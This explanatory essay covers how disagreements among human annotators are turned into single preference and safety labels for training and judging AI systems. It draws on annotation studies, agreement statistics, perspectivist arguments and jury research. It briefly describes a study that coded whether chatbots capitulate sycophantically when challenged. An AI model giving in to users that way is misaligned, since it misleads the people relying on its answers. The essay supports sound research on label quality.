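# How group discussion of disagreements shapes the human labels used to train and judge AI systems

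## How do disagreements between annotators become a single label?

Human labels are people's recorded judgments of AI outputs, which developers use to train and test AI systems. An annotator, the person who assigns a label, may give a preference label by marking the better of two chatbot answers. The annotator may also give a safety label by marking whether, or how far, a single answer is harmful or breaks a written policy. Many projects have a small panel of annotators label the same item, and the annotators often disagree.

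How often annotators disagree depends on the item. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators checked each sampled item against a stated safety rule. A language model had generated the dataset's labels, and the annotators' individual answers matched them 88.1% of the time for the simplest queries. The match rate was 72.6% for model responses, which the benchmark's builders had deliberately placed near the edge of the policy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

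Most training and testing software is built for one answer per item, so when annotators disagree, someone has to turn their answers into a single label. One common way is to have the annotators discuss the item until they agree. Discussion can correct an annotator who misread the item, but it can also lead one who read it correctly to give in, and the final label doesn't show which happened.

### From three answers to a training example

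Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chatbot lists the combinations and names the gas each one produces. The developer's policy allows safety advice but forbids instructions for making toxic substances. Three annotators read the exchange separately. Two mark the answer safe because it reads like the warning on a bottle. The third marks it harmful because someone could use the same list to make the gas.

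The project now holds three records, called annotator-level labels, each containing the item, an annotator's identifier and that annotator's answer. Under a majority rule, a script counts the annotators' answers and writes one line to the training file, containing the question, the chatbot's answer and the label "safe". The line would look the same if all three annotators had said "safe".

Developers can train a safety classifier on such lines. Preference labels are made in a similar way. If two of the three annotators prefer the chatbot's answer to a refusal, the file records the answer as the winner. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give winning outputs higher scores, and developers use its scores to train another model.

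The settled label also serves as an answer key for testing LLM judges, language models that grade or compare outputs in place of a person. A judge that calls the cleaning-products answer harmful is marked wrong, even though one in three annotators also called it harmful. Such items can change a judge's score considerably. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an LLM judge giving two-way verdicts matched the winning human answer 93% of the time when all five annotators had agreed, and about 76% of the time when only two of the five had. The file doesn't show whether "safe" means the correct reading of the policy or the opinion of most readers.

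### Ways of settling a split

The simplest procedures use a rule to aggregate the annotators' independent answers, without discussion. The usual rule is majority vote. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 48 took the majority answer. A few instead counted a post as hateful once the share of "hateful" votes passed a chosen threshold. A label chosen by vote doesn't show how close the vote was or what reasons the annotators had. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, gives an example. Three crowd workers considered whether a student's request for a complete lab report genuinely fit one of the benchmark's risk categories. Two thought it did and one was unsure, but the final label, "Aligned", doesn't show that doubt.

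Adjudication settles disagreements case by case. In 27 of the hate-speech datasets, the creators brought in further annotators from outside the original pool, and elsewhere a senior colleague often decides. When one person's ruling replaces the panel's range of answers, the team never learns whether a second senior person would have agreed, because nobody else rules on the same item. The choice of authority also matters. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in AI-written medical answers, the researchers reviewed disagreements both by a medical expert's judgment and by checking the passage against authoritative publications. According to the study, a split may come from an annotator who often misses information, a wrongly entered value, or a real difference of view. The final label does not show which of these caused it.

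Deliberation means that annotators exchange reasons before giving a final answer, and a consensus label is the one they agree on. Only eight of the hate-speech datasets used meetings to resolve disagreements. Wang and colleagues think this is too few, because voting leaves the sources of disagreement unexamined, but their survey did not measure label quality. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used discussion for their own reference labels, with a third annotator for cases they could not resolve. They expected the results to be more accurate than independent answers, a common assumption that needs evidence. Discussion reveals annotators' reasons, but a spreadsheet with one "final" column has no place to record them. If the annotators also overwrite their first answers, later readers cannot tell who changed their mind.

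Sometimes a disagreement exposes a gap in the instructions, so the project rewrites them and labels the items again. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes one case in detail. Annotators had to code the basis of a chatbot's conversational repair as "principled" or as "capitulation", and in a pilot their agreement fell below the researchers' threshold of 0.7. The researchers then required a verbatim quotation for every "principled" code, told annotators to choose "capitulation" when the basis was ambiguous, and added a code for borderline cases. Agreement rose to 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for the other. Some of that rise may come from the default, since it has unsure annotators choose the same code. The new rubric is also more conservative about "principled" codes, as the researchers acknowledge, so the old and new labels don't measure quite the same thing. Relabelling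 also costs money. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) calls retraining every group of annotators at each revision cost-prohibitive, and proposes language models as labellers partly for that reason.

A project can also drop items that annotators disagree on. Nine of the hate-speech datasets exclude disputed posts. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), the researchers excluded items whose ambiguity they could not reconcile, explaining that this keeps difficult cases from "artificially lowering" the agreement figures. "Artificially" is open to challenge, since the annotators really did disagree. Dropping these items also makes the test easier for any model evaluated on the rest.

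The last option is to keep every answer. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find and fix unclear instructions. Five annotators then labelled each item independently, and the researchers kept the remaining disagreements. All five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as a sign that bad instructions were not the main cause of the disagreements. A project may store such answers as a soft label, a distribution such as 67% safe and 33% harmful, which records the split but not who chose which label. Annotator-level labels record both, but somebody must still choose one answer whenever a system has to block a reply or let it through.

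### How 2026 datasets combine the methods

Real projects combine these procedures, and the combination determines which disagreements are visible. Hazra and colleagues validated *SafeTutors* in three stages. Two undergraduates per subject first checked whether each item was scientifically sound, discussed their disagreements live, and referred any they couldn't resolve to a senior researcher in the learning sciences. Doctoral students then judged whether each item fitted its risk category. A second person judged only a 30% sample, so the other items each had one student's answer and no disagreement could arise. In the crowd stage, three workers voted on each item, and the senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items that had no majority. The same researcher reviewed 57 items on which the earlier stages conflicted. Of these, 21 were removed from the benchmark and 36 were kept with a flag.

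In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave when a task turns risky, three annotators independently labelled each of 243 items. They were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67, and gave three different answers on 11. Reviewers then assigned final labels to the unresolved cases, and the project stored these rulings separately from the annotators' answers, which stayed unchanged. The project dropped eight further items, four because they had no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. The number of ties depends partly on the answer options. Three people choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" always produce a majority, so that question had no ties, while the question with six types of action had four.

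*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese safety benchmark for which three language models first labelled each of 37,660 query-response pairs as safe, unsafe or disputed. When the models agreed, their answer became the provisional label and human experts inspected a random 20% of those pairs. When the models split two to one, a fourth model decided and experts inspected 40%. When all three differed, the fourth model again decided and experts inspected 80%. Three experts labelled the inspected pairs independently, then discussed the cases they could not settle, and their ruling overrode the models' labels. The published benchmark includes 465 pairs labelled "disputed" but excludes them from its unsafe-response rates.

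This routing directs expert time to where the models are least certain. But no person looked at four-fifths of the pairs on which the models agreed, so it is unknown whether people would have disagreed about them. Using models doesn't remove disagreement either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset.

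Many publications don't clearly explain how they resolved disagreements between annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found majority voting in 34% of labelling datasets and manual curation in 14%. For another 46%, the publications described the method unclearly or left it out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that papers often omitted details such as adjudication and agreement values, and that the omissions were worse when researchers used the labels to evaluate models than when they were building a dataset.

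### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a safety study of conversational AI for clinical use, two annotators gave the same verdict on 55 of 60 trials, or 91.7%. Two people answering at random would also agree sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall proportions of answers but assigned them to items at random. The study's kappa of 0.831 implies a pₑ of about 0.507, since (0.917 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) ≈ 0.83.

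If nearly all of 60 items are harmless, both annotators might say "safe" on 54 and "harmful" on one, while the first alone says "harmful" on three and the second alone on two. They again agree on 55 of 60. But the first says "harmful" four times and the second three times, so pₑ = (56 × 57 + 4 × 3) / 60² = 0.89, and kappa falls to about 0.24. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls such a gap between raw agreement and kappa a prevalence artifact and warns against reading it as proof of poor work. A safety team might still worry, because the two annotators agreed on only one of the six items that either of them flagged.

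Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and handles more than two annotators. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On the safe-or-unsafe question in *AURA-Eval*, the three annotators were unanimous on 70 items and split two to one on 14. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is (70 + 14/3) / 84 = 0.889 and Dₒ is 0.111. Shang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.759. *Reflective Computing* (2026) takes its thresholds from Krippendorff and treats data as reliable at 0.80 or above and as good enough for tentative conclusions from 0.667. By those thresholds, the safe-or-unsafe labels support only tentative conclusions.

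All these statistics depend on the annotators having answered separately. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, requires coders to work independently and not communicate about the task, so that researchers can learn whether other people with the same instructions would produce the same data. The two annotators in *When Patients Cut In* discussed their five disagreements and settled all of them. Kappa computed after that discussion would have been 1.0, whether one annotator had found a rule the other had overlooked, the more senior one had insisted, or they had tossed a coin. The researchers reported the kappa from before the discussion, 0.831, which reflects the annotators' independent judgments.

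The annotators for *SafeTutors* discussed a pilot round before labelling new items on their own. Their later agreement is therefore evidence that they had come to share a standard, although the written guideline may not include everything they agreed on in discussion.

Published agreement figures are not always based on independent answers. *The Body as Status* (2026), a study of fitness videos on TikTok, reports "post-consensus" kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for its main categories, after pairs of coders had met to reconcile contested cases. Readers cannot tell from these figures how often the pairs agreed before they met. *Reflective Computing* takes all its reliability figures from the first, independent round. The two researchers who coded the data for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) worked by consensus throughout, so they report no kappa between themselves. Instead, they tested whether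 a machine annotator that had played no part in developing the codebook could apply it and reach the same codes.

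## What is a preference or safety label supposed to represent?

A high kappa shows that people working separately gave the same answers, but those may not be the answers the project needed. The same is true of agreement reached after a discussion.

Whether discussion improves a label depends on what the label is meant to represent. Suppose the three annotators who split two to one over the cleaning-products answer discuss it and all settle on "safe". If the label is meant to show how the developer would apply its policy, the discussion has helped only if the developer would also say "safe". But if the label is meant to show what users think, and a third of users would call the answer harmful, the original split was the better record.

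### Three roles for annotators

Developers rarely say what they intend labels to represent, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). The paper separates three roles that annotators might play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses reward models.

In the extension model, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers used this model for InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for selecting annotators. When an annotator dissents, this suggests that someone has misjudged what the designers want, and the majority may be wrong. Having annotators discuss a case until they agree is appropriate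 if it brings them closer to the designers' view. However, asking the designers is more direct, and they have no reason to accept a consensus they think is wrong.

In the evidence model, annotators help the developer find something out, which may be a fact such as whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why several annotators are better than one here. If each of three annotators is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. A dissenter is probably mistaken, but may be the only one who knows any chemistry. Discussion is useful for such questions because that person can explain the point to the others. But it can also make the errors less independent if two annotators follow a confident third, and only experiments on discussion can show which effect is larger.

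The developer may instead want evidence about community opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Dissenting answers are then part of the result, as in a poll, and persuading the panel to agree would distort it. Coyne recommends reporting the percentage who said "yes" and advises against using agreement between annotators as a quality check.

In the authority model, annotators decide what the system should do because they represent the people it affects, as a kind of "mini-legislature". A dissenter has lost a vote but hasn't made a mistake. Discussion suits this model because legislatures deliberate, but they don't need unanimity, and Coyne treats majority rule as the default. People have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can hope to win others, but a minority that loses every time has little such hope. The model also requires that the annotators be a random or representative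 selection of the population, and that the developer agree to be bound by their decisions. Three crowd workers on a labelling platform don't meet the first condition, and developers seldom explicitly accept the second.

Projects often mix these roles. When Anthropic trained a model to be helpful and harmless in 2022, it let crowdworkers interpret those words as they saw fit, but it also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the channel diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own, though it may have been necessary in practice. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because an annotator checking whether an answer is "harmless" might apply company policy, personal opinion or a guess about what most people think. If a panel of such annotators reaches consensus, its members may have agreed on which standard to apply, and the label won't show which one.

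Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Annotators would give evidence about the facts of a medication dose and about community standards for offensive song lyrics. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, while representatives of the public would decide whether it should take a position on a political controversy. The cleaning-products answer would need at least two labels, one for whether the list is accurate and one for whether the chatbot should give it.

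### Applying a rule or recording a range of views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ask dataset builders to make a related choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one rule, set out in the guidelines, whatever they personally think of it. A company that moderates posts under a content policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works as a survey, which is what a researcher needs to study how beliefs about hate speech vary.

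To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Group | Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether the annotator personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
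| Prescriptive | Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than members of the descriptive group did, so the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines, not from merely asking about "criteria". The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show whether the guidelines defined hate speech well.

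In a prescriptive project, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and discussion can help find out which. In a descriptive project, a disagreement may be a real difference of belief or a mistake, and there is no correct label to check it against. Pushing annotators towards consensus would defeat the purpose of a descriptive project, which is to survey their opinions. A very small panel would also defeat it, since Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They think most datasets serve neither the prescriptive nor the descriptive purpose properly, because their builders never decided whether to encourage or discourage personal judgment.

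### Four reasons for one disagreement

People running a labeling project need to know why annotators disagree before they choose a remedy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* separates failures in carrying out the task, ambiguous policy wording and differing values. Missing information is a fourth possible cause, because an annotator can follow clear instructions carefully and still lack a relevant fact. Any of these four could explain why the third annotator marked the cleaning-products answer harmful.

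An annotator who disagrees with the others may have mistakenly labelled the user's question, when the task was to label the chatbot's answer. A study of DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations, found that some annotators regularly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot responded safely. Discussion works well for this kind of mistake, since a colleague can point it out and nobody has to give up an opinion.

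The annotators may have had different information. Perhaps the third is a chemist who noticed that the chatbot named the wrong gas for one pair of products. A discussion could spread that knowledge, which a majority vote would discard. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one evaluator sees a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the AI's output. If she works alone, her colleagues never learn about the risk and the project may treat her answer as an outlier.

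The guidelines may be unclear about whether the chatbot's list is permitted safety advice or forbidden instructions. The panel can agree on a reading, but another panel may agree on the opposite, so the developer has to amend the policy. Some DICES annotators, for instance, thought it was unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject when a user said something objectionable. The experts' reference label was "safe", but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough.

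Or the annotators may have different values. All three know the facts and read the policy the same way, but the policy leaves them to weigh benefit against risk. Two care more about preventing accidental poisonings, and the third cares more about the rare reader who would make the gas on purpose. Hearing the reasons may change someone's mind, but if it doesn't, a consensus label only records who gave way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health AI, found that disagreements between experts were also normative and came from the frameworks they used.

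These causes are hard to tell apart from labels alone. In DICES, college-educated annotators as a group marked a reply suggesting tea for a cough as unsafe, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe. The first group may have known more about medicine, or may have been warier of medical advice from a chatbot. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out that clarifying a vague policy can also mean choosing between values. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, although people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. A project can also test whether a dissent is just noise.

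### The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism holds that some of this disagreement is legitimate and belongs in the data. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that some items have no correct answer because reasonable people who fully understand the task can still differ. A majority vote also gives every annotator equal weight, though some know more about the subject and some face worse consequences if the system is wrong.

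An annotator whose answers are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If a post insults a community and only one annotator belongs to it, that person may understand the post best, and the average may reflect prejudice. A project that confuses the two meanings of "bias" may remove its best-informed annotators as noise.

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the broader risk that some part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. Majority voting, recruiting too narrow a group and publishing only the final labels can all do this. Fazelpour and Fleisher consider the damage both ethical and epistemic, since the system may treat marginalised groups unfairly and make more errors. Their argument also applies to tasks with right answers, such as labelling clinical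 data, where a minority of experts may have noticed something the others missed.

Perspectivists have reason to be wary of discussion. According to Valette's *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024), the Perspectivist Manifesto objects to harmonising labels, which can happen when a deliberation ends with dominant members overriding minority opinions. Fazelpour and Fleisher share the worry about forced agreement but want annotators to talk more, because people who work in isolation can't learn from each other or answer objections, and averaging their votes afterwards doesn't make up for that. They propose an exchange of reasons that doesn't have to end in consensus.

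### Objections and replies

One objection to perspectivism is that some answers are wrong. Valette accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. An annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, and it may reflect tiredness and tedious, badly paid work more than any perspective. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that even sincere and widely shared preferences can be harmful. They want developers to train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for different values only where those requirements are met.

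Perspectivists can accept much of this. Fleisig and colleagues say that annotators might reasonably label a painted bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat", and they ask projects to state such limits openly. To catch careless work without punishing dissent, they suggest checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher also deny that every minority position deserves to be included. A minimum standard like Kazeev and Phan's still leaves many safety labels undecided. For example, the cleaning-products answer could be accurate, honest and lawful, and annotators could still disagree about whether the chatbot should give it.

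Another objection is that a deployed system has to act one way. Developers want consistent, usable products, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that this tends to favour a single coherent response over a range of views. Fleisig and colleagues reply that societies routinely make binding decisions without everyone agreeing. A chatbot can also often satisfy several people at once. If one annotator wants an answer that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, the model can write a short answer that doesn't discriminate. Similarly, it could warn the user which cleaning products never to mix without naming the gases they would produce.

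This reply is weaker for a safety filter, which must either allow or block content and so has to go against some people's views when they disagree. Fleisig and colleagues argue that giving each user a personalised model doesn't remove the problem either, because the developer must still decide when to refuse a user's preference, for example when it would reinforce misinformation.

The need to apply policies consistently is the most persuasive objection for safety work. If a company has a written rule, identical posts shouldn't be treated differently because the moderators' values differ. Once the rule is settled, prescriptive labelling is the right choice, and a dissent usually points to a labelling error or a gap in the rule. But someone has to choose the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can ignore minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They also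 see an advantage in writing the rule down, since outsiders can read and challenge it. Outsiders have no stated rule to challenge when labels come from a majority vote on an undefined word like "harmful".

Projects also have to decide whose views to collect. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. A medical task needs people with medical training, while a task about a community's norms needs views from across the community. Lived experience can count as expertise. Majority voting is also a choice within this range, though projects often make it by default. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that recruiting by demographic group isn't enough, because belonging to a marginalised group doesn't by itself give someone what they call a standpoint, an understanding that people develop by examining and resisting the group's situation together. They recommend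 working with community leaders and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have it.

### First reactions and considered judgments

Keeping every annotator's answer makes sense only if the answers express real views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on or form a preference on the spot from small cues. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped. The study suggests several remedies, including deliberation in which annotators state their criteria before they commit to an answer.

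Such findings support the claim that a view reached after hearing reasons should count for more than a first reaction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful mainly as a sign of those deeper commitments. An annotator who has considered the main arguments is more likely to give an answer that fits those commitments.

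Political scientists have made a similar case about opinion polls. An ordinary poll records what people think, however little thought they have given the subject. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* describes an alternative, the Deliberative Poll, which aims to show what people would think if they knew more and thought harder. For the first one, in Manchester in April 1994, 301 people from a national random sample spent a weekend on crime policy. They talked in small moderated groups, questioned experts and politicians, and then answered the same policy questions they had answered before the event. Fishkin argues in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that values such as liberty and equality are slogans until people weigh them in a particular choice. Labeling borderline safety cases often requires people to weigh values in this way.

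The argument has limits when applied to annotation. Fishkin asks for balanced briefing materials, trained moderators and a sample large enough to represent the public. Three annotators in a chat window have none of these, so their opinion after discussion may simply be that of whoever argued best. A considered judgment is also the wrong target for some projects. If a developer wants to predict how users will react to an answer, users who haven't discussed it at length are better evidence.

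The argument does not favour a consensus label either. Fishkin contrasts Deliberative Polls with juries, where members can find it hard not to go along with the group. Participants in a Deliberative Poll give their final answers in confidential questionnaires, so they can hear every argument and still disagree. An annotation project could do the same by having panel members exchange reasons and then relabel the item in private.

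Annotators may be able to reflect without a group. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lays out the decisions behind different possible answers to a question. In the study, people wrote instructions for how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after using the tool. Participants said the tool helped them see and understand those decisions. The study had only 15 participants across annotation, philosophy and poetry tasks, and their impressions can't show whether the tool would produce better labels.

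## What happens to minority opinions in juries?

A panel of annotators that talks until everyone agrees works much like a jury. Researchers have studied juries since the 1950s, and their work shows what happens to people who start a discussion in the minority. But six to twelve jurors hear the same trial, sometimes for days, and if they can't agree the result is a mistrial. Annotators usually work in smaller groups, spend far less time on each item and have to produce a label.

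Much of the jury evidence is indirect. After researchers recorded several American juries in 1955, a public outcry led the federal government and most states to bar researchers from the jury room. Since then, researchers have relied mainly on court records, jurors' memories and mock juries, in which volunteers decide a simulated case.

### First ballots and final verdicts

The best-known finding comes from *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials after the verdict and reconstructed how each jury had split on its first vote. The side with the most votes at that point won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined."

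A later review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), confirmed the pattern. Two-thirds of the studies used mock juries. In both field studies and experiments, the verdict the majority initially favored became the jury's verdict about 90% of the time.

The photograph comparison holds only if the first ballot shows what jurors thought when they entered the room. Sandys and Dillehay, who interviewed 142 people who had served on felony juries in Kentucky, doubted that it does. First ballots predicted verdicts well in their study too, but jurors had often discussed the case before voting. Some had probably changed their minds by then, which a comparison of first ballots with verdicts would miss. In an experiment by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 28% of mock juries voted as soon as they entered the room, while 35% discussed the evidence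 at length before voting.

Annotators' "initial" labels have the same weakness if the panel talked about the item before writing them down.

Deliberation also seems to matter more when there are more than two possible verdicts. Hastie and colleagues gave 69 mock juries a case with four possible verdicts, and 13 juries did not end with the one that most members had first preferred. Nine of those 13 reached a different verdict, and four reached none. Many safety labels also have several levels, so a panel's first majority may be less likely to determine the final label than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

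### Jurors who would have decided differently

A juror's vote doesn't always match their private opinion. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. After each trial, the jurors reported what verdict they would have reached as "a one-person jury".

In 38% of the juries, at least one juror would have decided differently from the jury as a whole. There were 351 such jurors, or 10% of the total. (In the article's abstract, the figure is over a third of jurors, but the tables show that this is the share of juries with a dissenter.) Of these dissenters, 269 (about three in four) went along with the majority, and 82 held out until the jury hung, meaning it ended without a verdict. The count leaves out anyone who started in the minority and won the others over, because that juror's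 opinion matched the final verdict.

It's harder to say how many of the 269 voted against their own judgment. As Waters and Hans point out, some jurors may have taken the question to mean their opinion before deliberation, and may have been persuaded later. More than 40% of the conforming dissenters said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. The dissenters had also been somewhat less certain of their first vote.

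But persuasion probably doesn't explain all of this conformity. On a seven-point scale, conforming dissenters rated their satisfaction with the decision at 4.9 on average, while jurors in the majority rated it at 6.1. The conforming dissenters also thought their fellow jurors were less open-minded and were more likely to say that one or two people had dominated. Losing an argument could also lead to these responses, so they don't show which dissenters were persuaded and which simply gave in. Waters and Hans conclude that unanimous verdicts include both real agreement and acquiescence.

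Few juries fail to reach a verdict. Munsterman's *Hung Juries* gives an average hung jury rate of 6.2% for felony trials in 30 state courts and 2.5% for federal criminal trials. The state average is close to the 5.5% that Kalven and Zeisel reported in 1966, but state rates ranged from 0.1% in one county in Washington State to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Some of the variation comes from differences in how courts count hung juries. In *A Profile of Hung Juries*, Mott, Kauder and colleagues (2003) applied three definitions to the trials in the four cities that Waters and Hans studied. Almost 13% of juries hung on at least one charge, about 10% on the most serious charge and 7.5% on every charge.

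Even the highest of those figures is about a third of the share of juries that included a private dissenter, so a hung-jury rate greatly understates how often jurors disagree. For the same reason, when an annotation project reports how few items its panels "failed to resolve", readers learn little about how many the panels disputed.

Dissenters hold out more often when they have allies. In juries that reached a verdict, the most common number of private dissenters was one, but in 58% of hung juries at least three people opposed the majority. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori, described by Devine and colleagues, six-person mock juries split four to two considered the death penalty. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with the two minority members placed together so that they outnumbered the third person. These juries generally hung and never chose the death penalty, while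 juries that met with all six members from the start usually chose it. On a three-person annotation panel that splits two to one, the dissenter has no ally.

### From an initial split to a verdict

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis introduced the social decision scheme, a table that gives the chance of each group decision for every possible initial split of opinion. If π(k) is the chance that a jury begins with k members in favour of conviction, and d(k) is the chance that such a jury convicts, then the overall conviction rate is the sum of π(k) × d(k) over all values of k. The scheme relates initial splits to final decisions without any assumption about why people change their minds.

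Devine and colleagues combined the results of many studies, nearly all with mock juries, to build such a table. These are their figures for six-person juries:

| Initial split (guilty–not guilty) | Number of juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 52 | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 5–1 | 164 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
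| 2–4 | 344 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |
| 0–6 | 97 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Jurors who started as the only dissenter sometimes prevented a verdict but almost never won the others over. Of the 357 juries with a single dissenter, 37 hung and six reached the dissenter's verdict. Mock juries hang far more often than real ones, partly because experimenters give them so little time, so the hung-jury figures in the last column would be lower for real juries.

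Voting order, as well as the initial split, can affect a jury's verdict. Davis and colleagues had evenly divided mock juries vote either in a set order or all at once. When the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, 75% of the juries acquitted, compared with 61% when those who favoured conviction went first and 69% when everyone voted at once. The order in which people announce their answers might have a similar effect in a labelling discussion.

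### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

In the table, two jurors who favoured acquittal won over the other four in 19.7% of juries, but two who favoured conviction did so in only 3.5%. MacCoun and Kerr found the same imbalance in a 1988 analysis of 12 studies. Juries acquitted 94% of the time when two-thirds of the jurors initially favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67% of the time when two-thirds initially favoured conviction.

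The standard of proof is a likely explanation. A criminal jury should acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about guilt, so jurors who favour conviction have to answer every doubt the others raise. Jurors who favour acquittal need to raise only one doubt that their opponents can't dismiss, and they don't have to show that the defendant is innocent.

The evidence from real juries is less consistent. Among juries that split evenly on the first ballot, Kalven and Zeisel found that half of ten convicted, and Sandys and Dillehay found that 71% of 24 did, compared with only 15% in the mock juries above. Waters and Hans also found that large first-vote majorities prevailed about equally often on either side, 89% of the time for conviction and 87% for acquittal. Munsterman, writing about the same research project, reports that more than 12% of juries with a large majority for conviction acquitted.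 That is hard to reconcile with the 89% figure, which leaves only 11% for acquittals and hung juries combined.

Waters and Hans found that jurors in the minority held out more often when they favoured acquittal. Of 167 jurors who privately favoured acquittal against a majority for conviction, 59 (35%) hung the jury. Of 184 who favoured conviction against a majority for acquittal, 23 (12.5%) did. In real trials, a preference for acquittal seems to help jurors resist the majority, but there is less evidence that it helps them persuade the majority.

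Some labelling guidelines also set a default label for cases where annotators are unsure. The revised rubric for chatbot repairs described earlier, for example, made "capitulation" the answer for ambiguous cases. A safety guideline might similarly include the rule "when in doubt, mark unsafe". By analogy with the reasonable-doubt standard, an annotator who favoured "unsafe" would then only need to raise a doubt, while one who favoured "safe" would have to remove it.

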